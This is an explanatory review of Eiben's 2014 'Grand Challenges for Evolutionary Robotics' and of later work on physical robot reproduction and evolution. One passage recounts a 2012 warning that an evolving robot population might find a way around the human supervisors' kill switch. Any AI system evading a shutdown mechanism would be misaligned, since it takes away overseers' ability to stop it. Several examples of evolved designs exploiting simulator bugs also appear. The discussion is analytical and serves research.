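# Gusz Eiben's 2014 "Grand Challenges for Evolutionary Robotics" and how far they have been met

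## What the 2014 article asked for and where its ideas came from

Evolutionary robotics uses artificial evolution to design robots' bodies, the software that controls them, or both. Engineers set up a process that generates many candidate designs, tests them, keeps the better ones and varies those, in loose imitation of natural selection. The field emerged in the 1990s, and most of its work since then has taken place in computer simulations. Usually only the software evolves, while the body stays as the experimenter designed it.

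In June 2014 Agoston (Gusz) Eiben, a computer scientist at VU Amsterdam, published a short article, *Grand Challenges for Evolutionary Robotics*. He proposed three goals for the field: an evolved robot whose design surprises people, robots that reproduce and evolve in the physical world, and an evolution of such robots that never settles on a final form. An ordinary experiment shows how far these goals were from normal practice.

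### One generation of an evolving robot

*Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2015), a survey that Eiben co-wrote, uses the example of an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in a maze. The robot's body is fixed, but its controller evolves. The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and here it is a neural network. The experiment begins with a batch of codes, called genotypes, which are usually random. In the simplest arrangement, a genotype is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each connection in the network. The computer translates each genotype into a phenotype, the thing that the code specifies, here a working controller. It then runs the robot in the maze for a while and records where the robot ends up. The closer the robot stops to the exit, the higher its score, called its fitness. The experimenter chooses the formula for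 the score, called the fitness function.

The algorithm next picks parents, favouring genotypes with high fitness. It makes new genotypes from them through crossover, which mixes the codes of two parents at random, and mutation, which makes random changes to a code. It tests the new genotypes in the same way and repeats the cycle until it has run a set number of evaluations or some robot is good enough.

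This procedure works without any understanding of mazes. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, reviewed experiments in which the first robots had random genomes and moved without coordination. After a few hundred generations, their descendants could orient themselves, escape predators and cooperate, using networks of only a few dozen neurons.

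The genotype can also describe the robot's morphology, meaning which parts its body has and how they join. This is useful because body and controller depend on each other. Doncieux and colleagues compare two robotic hands. The Shadow hand has 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and is hard to control. The "jamming" gripper from Cornell, an elastic bag of grains with a vacuum pump, has one degree of freedom and is easy to control. An engineer who chooses the hand first therefore also determines, perhaps without noticing, how difficult the software will be.

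It also matters whether the maze is real or simulated. A simulator is fast and never wears out, but designs that evolve in simulation mostly fail on the real robot. Researchers call this loss of performance the reality gap. Every simulator gets some of the physics wrong, and a gait that relies on such an error scores just as well as one that would work on a real robot, so selection keeps both.

Several remedies exist, and Doncieux and colleagues acknowledge their drawbacks. In 1995 Nick Jakobi and colleagues proposed adding noise to the badly simulated features so that no design could rely on them, but this penalises designs that are excellent but slightly fragile. Later researchers tested about a dozen controllers on the real robot during the run and used the results to predict which simulated behaviours would carry over. This confines the search to behaviours the simulator models accurately.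 Testing every candidate on hardware removes the gap between simulation and reality, but the realistic limit is then roughly a few hundred evaluations, because physical tests can't be sped up and robots break.

### The three challenges

*Frontiers in Robotics and AI* was in its first year in 2014, and it launched several of its specialty sections with a "grand challenge" article. Eiben wrote the one for evolutionary robotics, Mel Slater wrote one for virtual environments, and Mikhail Prokopenko wrote one for computational intelligence. Eiben's article is an opinion piece with no experiments and little space for argument. The journal accepted it two weeks after receiving it.

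Eiben first sets two conditions for a grand challenge. It must be tangible, because the ultimate aim of robotics is to build physical machines that operate in the real world, whatever their material. It should also demonstrate evolution, either some property of it or the whole process. These conditions exclude controllers that exist only in a simulator and useful robots that owe nothing in particular to evolution.

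Eiben calls his first challenge the Robot Kangaroo. He observes that for thousands of years people drew dragons and chimeras that were mostly combinations or exaggerations of animals they already knew, and that before the discovery of Australia no one in Europe had imagined an animal with a pouch. The challenge is to evolve a robotic counterpart to the kangaroo, whose body, control system or behaviour surprises people. Such a design would be "cool", but also useful, because engineers could take it apart, work out why it functions and perhaps correct their theories. Eiben offers no test for surprise. He concedes that it is subjective, but argues that beauty is too, and people still judge it in contests such as Miss Universe.

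The second challenge, and the central one, is self-reproducing robots that evolve "in real time and real space". It requires a mechanism that makes a new physical robot from the genetic information of one or two existing ones. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) later split such reproduction into two steps. The first, producing the offspring's genotype, is purely digital, and evolutionary computing has long had methods for it. The second, building the robot that the genotype specifies, is the hard part.

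Eiben expects several advances once robots can reproduce physically. Experimenters would close the reality gap by testing mainly in the physical world and using simulators only occasionally, the reverse of the usual practice. Evolution could adapt robots while they operate, whereas at present it mostly optimises their designs beforehand. Bodies and controllers could evolve together, and researchers could study how body and mind shape each other. Eiben places the reality gap and the evolution of bodies under the second challenge, as things that physical reproduction would let researchers tackle, though someone who knows the field might expect each to be a grand challenge in its own right.

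The third challenge is to build a system of physical robots that undergo open-ended evolution in an open environment. Such evolution keeps producing new forms and has no final solution, whereas the maze experiment ends once a robot does well enough. The version closest to biology has no fitness function. Only robots that cope with their surroundings survive and reproduce, which Eiben calls environmental selection. He allows that experimenters could add their own preferences. Biologists stand to gain at least as much as engineers, because they would have a physical model of evolution that they could use to study, for instance, the minimal conditions evolution requires. Eiben hopes to see new species emerge, or something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago.

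Eiben presents all this as a draft. He writes that the paper will have achieved its main goal if the community discusses and revises the list and ends up with a version that has broad support. By that standard, the article's success does not depend on whether anybody has built the robots.

### The 2012 paper

Much of the second challenge condenses an argument from *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012), which describes the history of evolution as a series of moves from one medium to another. In the nineteenth century, evolution was a theory that explained living things. In the twentieth, computers let people run evolutionary processes of their own, but only on digital objects. Engineers sometimes built the results, such as an antenna or a chair, after they had evolved in software. The paper proposed making the process itself physical, and called this embodied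 artificial evolution, or the Evolution of Things. The 2014 article describes this step from software to hardware as a second major transition, following the first from "wetware", or living matter, to software.

Eiben and colleagues require that the evolving units be physical, that birth add an object to the world and death remove one, and that the environment do at least part of the selecting. They also want reproduction to be distributed, with individuals mating when they meet and no central program in charge, though they grant that this is not strictly necessary. Robots that evolve their controllers on board while keeping the same bodies count only as "weakly embodied", because only code is born or dies. The units need not be robots. The paper also discusses engineered bacteria, nano-robots that search for disease inside a patient, and jewellery.

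It closes with six grand challenges of its own. The table sets them beside the 2014 list.

| Challenge in 2012 | What it involves | Place in the 2014 article |
|---|---|---|
| Body types | Finding physical things, mechanical or biochemical, that people can produce and that can reproduce | Left open: any material will do |
| How to start | A mechanism of birth and inheritance; robots can assemble copies from ready-made modules, but cannot copy the motors and electronics inside | The core of the second challenge |
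| How to stop | A "kill switch" for human supervisors | Absent |
| Evolvability and rate of evolution | Progress fast enough for the use: hours for medical nano-robots, months for explorers on Mars | A topic of study under the third challenge |
| Process control | Steering evolution while it runs, and freezing it once the objects are good enough | A passing remark that selection can include the user's preferences |
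| Body-mind coevolution and lifetime learning | Evolving both together, with a period of learning after birth because an inherited mind may not fit the inherited body | Coevolution is in the second challenge; learning is absent |

The 2012 challenges were obstacles to overcome before physical evolution could run at all, whereas the 2014 challenges are achievements to aim for. Two of the 2014 challenges, the surprising design and the physical model for biology, were already in the 2012 paper, but it listed them among the expected benefits.

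This may explain why the 2014 article left out "how to stop". A switch that halts evolution does not demonstrate evolution, so it fails Eiben's second condition. Eiben does not give this reason himself, and the omission remains odd. The article still presents the originality of evolved designs as a promise, but it omits the warning he and his colleagues gave in 2012 that an evolving population might find a way around its kill switch that no human designer had thought of.

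### Who took up the list

The people most likely to revise the list were Nicolas Bredeche, Stéphane Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, whom Eiben thanks for discussions that shaped his views. They wrote the 2015 survey with him, and the four began it during his one-month visit to their institute in Paris. The survey never mentions the article, though it reuses, almost word for word, his description of the field as an "experimental toolbox" for questions about intelligent machines.

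Doncieux and colleagues list seven open issues of their own: real-world applications, the evolvability of natural species, the combination of evolution with learning, the relation to reinforcement learning (in which a machine learns from rewards), online learning in one or many robots, selection by the environment, and open-ended evolution. Only the last matches one of Eiben's challenges by name. Surprise appears later in the survey, where they expect evolution to find solutions that a human would neglect. The seven issues do not include physical reproduction, which is central to Eiben's programme.

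Outside this circle, a University of Oslo group used the article in *Exploring Mechanically Self-Reconfiguring Robots for Autonomous Design* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2018), citing it as the case for testing in hardware first and in simulation second. Their four-legged robot has motors that lengthen or shorten its legs within seconds, so an evolutionary algorithm can try out different bodies without anyone rebuilding the machine. Eight generations of eight designs took about 90 minutes. When the group reduced the power available to the joints, evolution produced different leg lengths and gaits, with no simulator involved and hence no reality gap. The robot's body does evolve in the physical world, though within narrow limits, as Nygaard and colleagues acknowledge. One robot takes on each shape in turn and no new robot is made, so the work takes up the second challenge's argument about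 hardware but not its demand for offspring.

The closest thing to the public discussion Eiben wanted is an editorial in the same journal. Long, Aaron and Doncieux (2018), in *Evolvability, Environments, Embodiment & Emergence in Robotics*, restate his three challenges accurately, then pose their own, which is to explain how a robot comes to have intelligent, goal-directed behaviour. They do not argue that his list is wrong or incomplete. Their challenge does not clearly meet his second condition, since a robot might acquire such behaviour without evolving. Howard (2022), in *From the lab to the field with Evolutionary Field Robotics*, proposes another agenda, which is to build closer ties with the engineers who make robots for outdoor work. None of this produced a revised list with broad support.

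By February 2026 the journal had counted 15,786 views and 34 citations for the article, which is not many for a piece addressed to a whole field. Even Eiben's own group seems to have made little use of it. The 2017 paper in which VU researchers reported a proof of concept for physical robot evolution cites his papers of 2012, 2013 and 2015, but not this one. When Eiben (2021) asked in *Real-World Robot Evolution* what still stood in the way of evolving robots, he returned to the six challenges of 2012, including the kill switch, and did not discuss the three of 2014.

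Most likely, the article summarised a programme already under way, and the people carrying it out worked from the more detailed papers. One was the 2013 paper on the Triangle of Life, a model of a robot's life cycle from construction through learning to maturity. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) builds on that model and on the Evolution of Things. In the editorial *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop* (2024), which Eiben co-wrote, Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues call the Triangle of Life the "roadmap" for robots that evolve in real time and real space. The 2013 paper is the only work they cite.

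## An evolved robot whose design surprises people

The Robot Kangaroo is the only one of the three challenges that does not require robots to reproduce. A single machine would be enough to meet it. Researchers had been building evolved robots for more than a decade when Eiben set the challenge, but it is difficult to decide whether any of them counts.

### The argument from the kangaroo

Eiben argues that people inventing an animal mostly recombine ones they know, whereas natural evolution produced something new, the pouch. He concludes that artificial evolution should also be able to produce a robot with an original body, controller or behaviour, because evolutionary computing had already produced solutions that people found unexpected.

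Eiben's history is imprecise, since Aboriginal Australians had lived with kangaroos for tens of thousands of years, and Europeans met a pouched animal, the American opossum, around 1500, a century before they reached Australia. But Eiben only needs the weaker claim that people did not think of the pouch until they saw one, which is plausible.

The inference from natural to artificial evolution is more doubtful. Natural evolution built the pouch out of cells over a very long time, whereas a robot experiment starts from parts that somebody chose. Lipson and Pollack (2000) argue in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* that elementary parts carry few of the designer's assumptions and leave many designs open. More complex components lead to acceptable designs sooner, but they rule out some designs that evolution might have found. An algorithm that rearranges finished legs does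 roughly what Eiben thinks people do when they draw a chimera.

### Surprise without a definition

Eiben answers the charge of subjectivity by noting that people judge beauty too. This works up to a point, because juries do reach verdicts on qualities they cannot define. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand anecdotes, reports that an entry made by an evolutionary algorithm was accepted into the University of Wyoming's juried student exhibition and won an award. The exhibition accepted about a third of its submissions and gave awards to about a fifth. But a beauty contest only ranks its entries, so it always produces a winner. A similar contest could pick the most surprising robot of the year without settling whether it was surprising enough to meet the kangaroo standard.

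Surprise also depends on what the judge already knows. Lehman and colleagues define it as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and treat it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They trust experimenters to report it, and warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to find a result predictable once someone has explained it. But experimenters benefit from striking results, and an ordinary robot may astonish a member of the public who has seen few of them. The most credible judges would be specialists who had said beforehand what they expected.

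One of the anecdotes comes close to this. Antoine Cully and colleagues were evolving gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, using an algorithm that looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed it would find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The surprise wears off once people have seen the video, as it does once they have seen a kangaroo, so it seems fairer to ask whether a design surprised informed people when it first appeared.

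Novelty is much easier to achieve than surprise. Almost any random arrangement of parts is new, but it surprises people only if it contradicts an expectation. Lehman and colleagues call a result creative if it is both original and effective, where "effective" means only that it functions. Eiben asks only for surprise, but he wants it so that engineers can take the design apart and learn from it, which assumes that the design works. An odd robot that can walk should therefore count even if it walks no better than an ordinary one.

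Some surprising designs only exploit errors in the simulator. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a program that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution then produced bodies of only a few cells. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground during one long step before the program registered any contact, and the program corrected this by pushing them upwards. These pushes gave the robots free energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change how the program set its time steps. The robots were novel, surprising and successful by the fitness function, but they could not work outside the simulator, so they fail Eiben's condition that a result be tangible.

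Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's robots pass that test. They were real machines with two wheels and two light sensors. A well-known way to make such a robot drive towards a light is to let each sensor control the wheel on the opposite side, but Watson and Ficici let evolution set the connections instead. Some robots reversed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in loops. The spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at high motor speeds, where the standard solution failed. The spinning robots also got stuck in corners less often, and differences between individual robots affected their performance less.

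Eiben allows behaviour alone to qualify, so these robots arguably met his challenge years before he set it. But few people would compare them to kangaroos, because the metaphor suggests a new kind of body, which is harder to evolve and then build.

### Two early successes, one of them not a robot

The strongest example of a useful evolved design is an antenna. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, used two evolutionary algorithms, one that evolved instructions for constructing the antenna and one that evolved a list of numbers describing it. They built and tested the best design from each, and both outperformed the antenna the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The first design took about 10 hours of computing, SpaceNews reported, and when the requirements changed the team produced a new one in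 less than a month. NASA launched the mission's three satellites on 22 March 2006, according to the agency's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*.

Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the antenna in a contest for evolved results that compete with human work. The contest gives some support to Eiben's reply, but its judges can compare each entry with a human design, and no such design exists for the Robot Kangaroo. An antenna also has no controller and does not need to move, so it is easier to simulate accurately than a walking machine.

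Lipson and Pollack evolved moving machines from 200 empty designs. Mutation added, changed and removed bars, artificial neurons and the connections between them. A neuron could attach to a bar and change its length, so the bar worked like a simple muscle. Fitness was the distance the machine's centre of mass travelled in simulation during 12 cycles of the neural network. Evolution ran for 300 to 600 generations. A 3D printer then made the bodies of three successful designs, including the joints, in 12 to 22 hours each, and people only had to snap in the motors. The robots had no sensors, so they could crawl but not react to anything.

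| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance when built, adjusted for scale (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

Lipson and Pollack were surprised that some machines were symmetrical, since nothing in the code required symmetry. They thought the likely reason was that a symmetrical machine tends to move in a straight line and so covers more net distance. The machines were modest, but evolution had assembled their bodies from almost nothing, which gives them a better claim to originality than any robot built from ready-made limbs. Progress afterwards was slow. Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* reviewed later work and praised RoboGen, an open-source system from the Swiss university EPFL, for making such experiments accessible, but judged it conceptually similar to Lipson and Pollack's system.

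### Why simulated designs fail when people build them

All three robots used the same mechanical principles to move in reality as in simulation, but only the tetrahedron covered the same distance. The other two slipped because the simulator's model of friction was unrealistic. The simulator overestimated its highest-scoring design the most, and the tetrahedron, which was the slowest of the three in simulation, was the fastest on a real floor.

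Jakobi's 1995 remedy was to add noise to the simulation and score each design on its average over many trials. A design that depends on one particular value of friction, for instance, does well in some trials and badly in others, so it scores lower on average than a design that copes with the whole range. The experimenter has to know roughly which features of the simulation are wrong and by how much.

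The other remedy, testing a few controllers on the real robot during the run, needs no such knowledge. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux published a version in 2013 that uses the gap between real and simulated behaviour in those tests to estimate the gap for similar, untested designs. The algorithm then looks for designs that score well both on performance in simulation and on how well they should transfer to the real robot. The method suits controllers better than bodies, however, because every real test of a new body requires building it.

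### Organisms made from frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) evolved small bodies from two kinds of simulated block, one passive and one that contracts. The algorithm scored each design by how far it moved in 10 simulated seconds, then replaced poor designs with randomly modified copies of better ones. They ran it 100 times from different random starting populations. They also used noise and learned from designs that failed.

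The first designs moved fast in simulation but were useless in practice. On average, they spent 47% of the gait cycle with no part of the body touching the ground, whereas the real organisms never left the bottom of the dish. Kriegman and colleagues turned such discrepancies into constraints for later runs. They also discarded designs that stopped working when the timing of the contractions varied at random, citing earlier evidence that resistance to noise in simulation predicts success in reality.

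They then built six copies of one design from frog embryo cells, using skin tissue as the passive material and heart muscle as the contracting material, and shaped each body by hand under magnification with forceps and a fine hot wire. In 27 trials of 10 minutes, the organisms moved in the direction that the simulation had predicted, though this is a weaker result than a match in speed or distance would be. When turned upside down, they travelled significantly less far, also as predicted, so the movement depended on the evolved shape and arrangement of tissue.

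Some of the designs that this project evolved for movement had a hole through the middle, which reduced drag. In simulation, the hole also happened to work as a pouch that could hold an object. For the next round, the researchers required every design to have a pouch and selected those that carried an object farthest. They reproduced the hole in frog tissue but added no muscle to that body, so the designs carried objects only in simulation.

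Eiben doesn't specify what a robot must be made of, so the organisms can qualify. They also evolved in the strict sense, through variation and selection, and worked once built. This makes them the best candidate for a new kind of body. However, the most startling thing about them is that they are alive, and people chose the living material, while evolution produced the shape.

### The modular robots of 2026

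Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) announces legged robots whose bodies "no human engineer would have conceived". They consist of identical half-metre modules, each with two rods joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a computer. According to the university, an evolutionary algorithm bred designs by combining and mutating them.

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, the research paper by Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), describes a different method, Bayesian optimisation. The team generated 500,000 random arrangements of up to five modules and trained a neural network to compress each arrangement into eight numbers. They then searched this compressed space using a statistical model that estimated which untried designs were promising and picked the next one to test. Each chosen robot learned to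 walk in simulation by trial and error, and its score updated the model. Although the robots look unusual, the work does not meet Eiben's second condition, that a grand challenge should demonstrate evolution, because the search involved no parents, offspring, mutation or crossover.

There are also reasons to discount the surprise. Yu and colleagues borrowed the idea of paired legs and a symmetrical stance from animals and required it in the three-legged design, but not in the four- and five-legged ones. They also could not find their own hand-designed, four-legged robot in the compressed space. When they encoded and decoded it, it came back with its front legs displaced, a longer spine and only one hind leg. A search that has trouble representing conventional bodies will tend to return unconventional ones, whether or not they are better.

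The study is more impressive as evidence on the reality gap. Yu and colleagues used a modern form of Jakobi's noise. In training, they randomised the robot's mass, dimensions, friction and motor properties and added noise to its sensor readings and commands. A remote computer controlled the real robots over WiFi. To imitate the delay this caused, Yu and colleagues had the simulated robot carry out the previous command instead of the current one half the time. They began with mild randomisation and increased it later, because too much at the start could teach a robot to stand still.

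The controllers then ran on the real robots without further training. The three designs from the search crossed sand, mud, grass, tree roots and bricks outdoors, and got up again after a wooden plank flipped them over. However, the researchers tested amputation on the four-legged robot they had designed by hand, so the evidence for the university's claims about surviving lost legs comes from that robot rather than the designs from the search.

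One group did this work with a handful of bodies, all made from a single type of module that the group could measure and model in detail. The work suggests that simulation is now a good enough guide for walking robots built from well-understood parts. Bodies made of unfamiliar parts or materials are still a harder test for simulation, and they seem more likely to produce a design as surprising as a kangaroo.

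## Robots that physically reproduce and evolve

Eiben's second challenge requires robots to reproduce physically and to keep evolving while they operate. Since 2014, one group has produced a single child from two working robots and another has evolved robot bodies in hardware for ten generations, but neither experiment met both requirements.

### The Triangle of Life

Most of this work follows the plan in *The Triangle of Life* (Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues, 2013), which divides a robot's life into three stages, from its own conception to the conception of its offspring.

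The process begins with construction, which Eiben and colleagues call birth. Once software has produced a new genotype, something has to build the robot, and they list three ways to do this. A central "birth clinic" could receive the parents' codes and assemble the child, one parent could take itself apart and supply the modules, or the robots could use a robotic version of seeds or eggs. Their example came from Symbrion, a European project in which small mobile robots joined up into a larger "organism". One robot acted as the seed and signalled which type of robot it needed and on which side. The robots that docked passed the signal on, and finally the flat structure stood up. Eiben's later work builds robots only in a central facility, partly for safety.

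The second stage is infancy, when the robot learns to control its body. The parents' bodies and controllers must have worked well together for the parents to reproduce. But crossover and mutation change both, so a child may end up with a motor that its controller cannot drive. In his 2021 paper, Eiben adds that even if the controller fits the body, there is probably a better one among the many possible. Infancy also tests the robot, which has to meet some standard, such as a minimum speed, before it may reproduce. This avoids wasting materials on the offspring of a robot that can barely move.

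In the third stage, mature life, the robot tries to survive, does any work it has been given and reproduces, perhaps several times. Eiben and colleagues also want it to repair itself, because real hardware always breaks down.

Eiben's ban on reproduction during infancy protects the population from weak newcomers. Nick Cheney and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite. In their algorithm, a new robot could have offspring at once but could not be removed until its controller had had time to improve, which protects unusual new bodies from established competitors. Eiben's rule seems better suited to physical robots, since every child of a weak newcomer uses up parts and printing time.

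### The robot baby

Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues at VU Amsterdam took two robots through this cycle once, as described in *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017). They designed both parents, a blue "spider" and a green "gecko", by hand from three kinds of part: a core holding a small computer and battery, plain bricks, and hinges with motors. The genotype was a tree, with the core at the root and the other parts branching off it. It also recorded each part's colour, so anyone looking at the child could see which parent a part came from. Printing one block took three hours, and printing and assembling a robot took about a day.

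Each robot started with a random controller. A camera above the arena tracked a marker on the robot's back to measure how far it moved, and a learning algorithm used that distance to adjust the rhythm of the motors. After about 30 tests, which took 20 to 30 minutes, the robots could cross the arena. They performed much worse than in simulation, partly because an average of 1.5 motors broke per run.

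Two red lights in a corner marked the mating area. When a robot's light sensor reached 85% of its maximum reading, the robot began broadcasting that it was ready to mate. Once both parents were broadcasting, they exchanged identification numbers and sent their genotypes to a server. They accepted each other by default because there were no other partners. The server swapped randomly chosen branches between the two tree-structured genotypes (subtree crossover), and the researchers printed and assembled the single resulting child.

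Jelisavcic and colleagues say that they demonstrated one reproduction cycle and did not try to create an evolving population, which would take many rounds of selection. They also argue that the manual work does not invalidate the concept. That seems right for reproduction, because the child's design came from its parents' codes and the people who built it added nothing of their own. The manual work is a bigger problem for evolution because it limits the number of robots.

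However, the experiment did not test the argument about mismatched controllers. The robots passed on only their bodies, so every newborn started without a working controller and had to learn from scratch.

The group thought a real population was feasible. They estimated that if they printed parts in advance, they could assemble at least six robots a day and 100 in a month. No more than 40 would exist at any one time, in an arena of about 80 square metres.

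### Ten generations built by a robot arm

Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, had already automated most of the building. Their "mother robot" was an industrial arm that glued together motorised cubes and smaller wooden ones. The genotype was a set of assembly instructions with one to five genes. Each gene specified how the arm should turn the half-built robot, which cube to add and where, and how the motor should move. The arm placed the finished robot in a test area, where a camera measured its speed. An evolutionary algorithm on a desktop computer used the speeds to breed the next generation.

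They did this five times, each time with ten generations of ten robots. The table gives the average speed of the three fastest robots in the first and last generations.

| Floor | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) | Particulars of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.6 | 2.9 | Five tests per robot |
| Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 | Each robot built three times |
| Carpet | 3.1 | 6.2 | Motor settings fixed, so only the bodies evolved |
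| Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 | Bodies and motor settings evolved |
| Soft foam | 5.0 | 7.2 | Began with successful designs from earlier runs; a person steadied unstable robots during building |

About 96% of the builds succeeded. The measurements were noisy, and even robots that the algorithm carried over unchanged scored differently from one generation to the next. But speed, which was measured without a simulator, rose in all five runs. In the third run, changes to the body alone doubled the speed.

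The arm also limited what could evolve. It could lift only 550 grams, which ruled out robots with more than three motors, and each half-built robot had to stand without support. In the first four runs, a single type of body took over the population. In the fifth run, when a person held the unstable robots, the bodies stayed more varied and new successful ones were still appearing in the last generation.

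This is evolution of physical bodies, but the robots' only role in reproduction was to be tested. They had no sensors, followed commands from the computer and were tested one at a time. A person then took them apart by hand and cleaned off the glue.

### What a thousand robots would cost

A hundred robots is a small number for an evolutionary algorithm. In 2021 Eiben made a rough estimate of how long 1,000 would take, assuming 12 hours to build each robot and one minute to test it. Building would take 12,000 hours and testing about 17, or roughly 501 days in total for one facility working day and night. Trying a new controller in an existing robot takes ten seconds to install it and a minute to test it, so 1,000 controllers take about 19 hours, and building one new body takes as long as trying about 600 controllers.

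These figures somewhat understate the burden of learning. If each of the 1,000 robots tried 1,000 controllers, the tests would take about 810 days in total, longer than building the robots. Robots can learn in parallel while the next one is being built, so the calendar time would be shorter, but learning saves time overall only if it reduces the number of bodies that evolution needs. Testing also wears out the hardware. If a run in the robot baby experiment consisted of about 30 tests, 1,000 tests would break around 50 motors.

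Eiben still recommends learning as one of three ways to save resources, because it brings out what a body can do before another is built. Without learning, evolution may discard a good body that happened to inherit a bad controller.

He also recommends filtering genotypes before building them. He takes two filters from a 2020 paper by Edgar Buchanan and colleagues, *Bootstrapping Artificial Evolution to Design Robots for Autonomous Fabrication*. One checks whether the available machinery can make the robot. The other checks whether the robot could operate, and would reject one without a battery, for example. In the Brodbeck experiment, the filter rejected about 19% of mutated one-gene genotypes and 55% of those with three genes, which saved the work of building them. However, a strict filter confines evolution to what one particular machine can build, and Eiben treats the effect of this on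 the results as an open question.

The last way to save resources is to breed real and simulated robots as one species. Both populations use the same genetic code, so a real robot and a simulated one can have a child, which the experimenter can create in the workshop, in the simulator or in both. The simulator supplies many candidates with little effort, and the physical tests supply genes that have worked in reality. A real robot need not have a simulated twin, as it does in the earlier methods that check some simulated designs on hardware.

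### The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

The University of York, Edinburgh Napier University, the University of the West of England in Bristol, and VU Amsterdam set out to combine these ideas in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project. According to York, the project aims to create a facility for robot reproduction and the real-time evolution of a colony that can perform tasks set by its users.

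Hale, Buchanan and colleagues presented a first version of the machine in *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (2019). A 3D printer makes a plastic "skeleton" in whatever shape the genotype specifies. A robot arm then attaches ready-made "organs", such as sensors and a "brain" containing the electronics and battery, and plugs in the cables. This allows far more varied bodies than gluing cubes together. In 2019 people still had to carry the skeleton from the printer to the arm and attach the wheels.

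Hale and colleagues also showed why the filter is necessary. When they switched it off in simulation, evolution produced some robots with overlapping organs, some with more organs than the workshop had in stock, and some too big for the printer. One of the overlapping designs scored highly because of a bug in the simulator.

The project did go on to run several physical generations. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, report four generations of five robots, 20 in all, alternating with evolution in simulation. Each round worked as follows:

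1. Ten separate populations evolved in simulation, with 50 robots in each. The researchers selected five of the 500 robots for their scores and the novelty of their bodies, and built them.
2. Each real robot explored an arena about two metres across with 64 floor tiles. Its score was the share of tiles it visited. It started with the controller from the simulation, then tried 80 variations and kept the best.
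3. The algorithm ranked the five by their score after learning and by how varied a set of bodies their genotypes produced when mutated. Mutated versions of the top four then started the next ten simulated populations. The winner supplied four of these, and the fourth-placed robot supplied one.

Real robots therefore passed on their genes, but a round of simulated evolution separated each one from its next physical descendants. Physical and simulated robots took turns, whereas Eiben had proposed, and Hale and colleagues had planned, that the two would interbreed freely. The physical robots also did not choose mates or reproduce while they worked.

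The evidence for progress is weak. With the controllers from the simulation, scores on the real floor rose from the first generation to the second, then fell in the third. Buchanan and colleagues suspect that the simulation had moved towards bodies that transferred badly to reality. They see an upward trend when they compare robots of the same rank across generations, such as the best from each. But each generation had only five robots, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

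A separate comparison of six robots supports Eiben's case for an infancy stage better than the robot baby did. In simulation, all six had visited between 14 and 18 tiles. On the real floor, the wheeled robots got stuck on the edges of the tiles, and the legged ones did better on average. All six improved after learning, and the wheeled robots appeared to gain the most. Selecting robots before they learn would therefore probably favour legs, while selecting them afterwards would be more likely to favour wheels.

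The team also timed the Robot Fabricator. Printing a skeleton took four hours and three minutes on average, cooling and removing it took about 25 minutes, and assembly took between three and six minutes. Somebody had to watch the machine, because only 11 of the 20 robots were assembled without a fault. The arm had no camera, so it failed to grip parts that people had put slightly out of place, and cables did not always connect.

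Buchanan and colleagues expect that the machine would run during working hours in a research laboratory and make about ten robots a week if no faults occurred. At that rate, 1,000 robots would take 23 months, longer than Eiben's 501 days even though each robot takes less than half the time he allowed. Two fabricators with three printers each would reduce this to four months.

### Passing on what a robot has learned

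Child robots would learn in less time if they started with what their parents had learned. Researchers call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Robots can do this easily because their learned controllers are sets of numbers, which software can copy into the child's code.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. VU researchers reported in *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* (2019) that robots performed better when they inherited their parents' learned controllers instead of the ones their parents had been born with. Another VU simulation study, *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2022), found that robots that learned evolved relatively more limbs and more symmetrical bodies than robots that did not.

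In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024), a VU team switched the ground from flat to rugged during evolution, and the robots that inherited learned controllers adapted faster. The team ran the evolution in a simulator and did separate experiments with physical robots. Inheritance is less obviously useful when the surroundings change, because a parent's skills may then be out of date, and earlier models of evolution had found no such benefit in rapidly changing environments.

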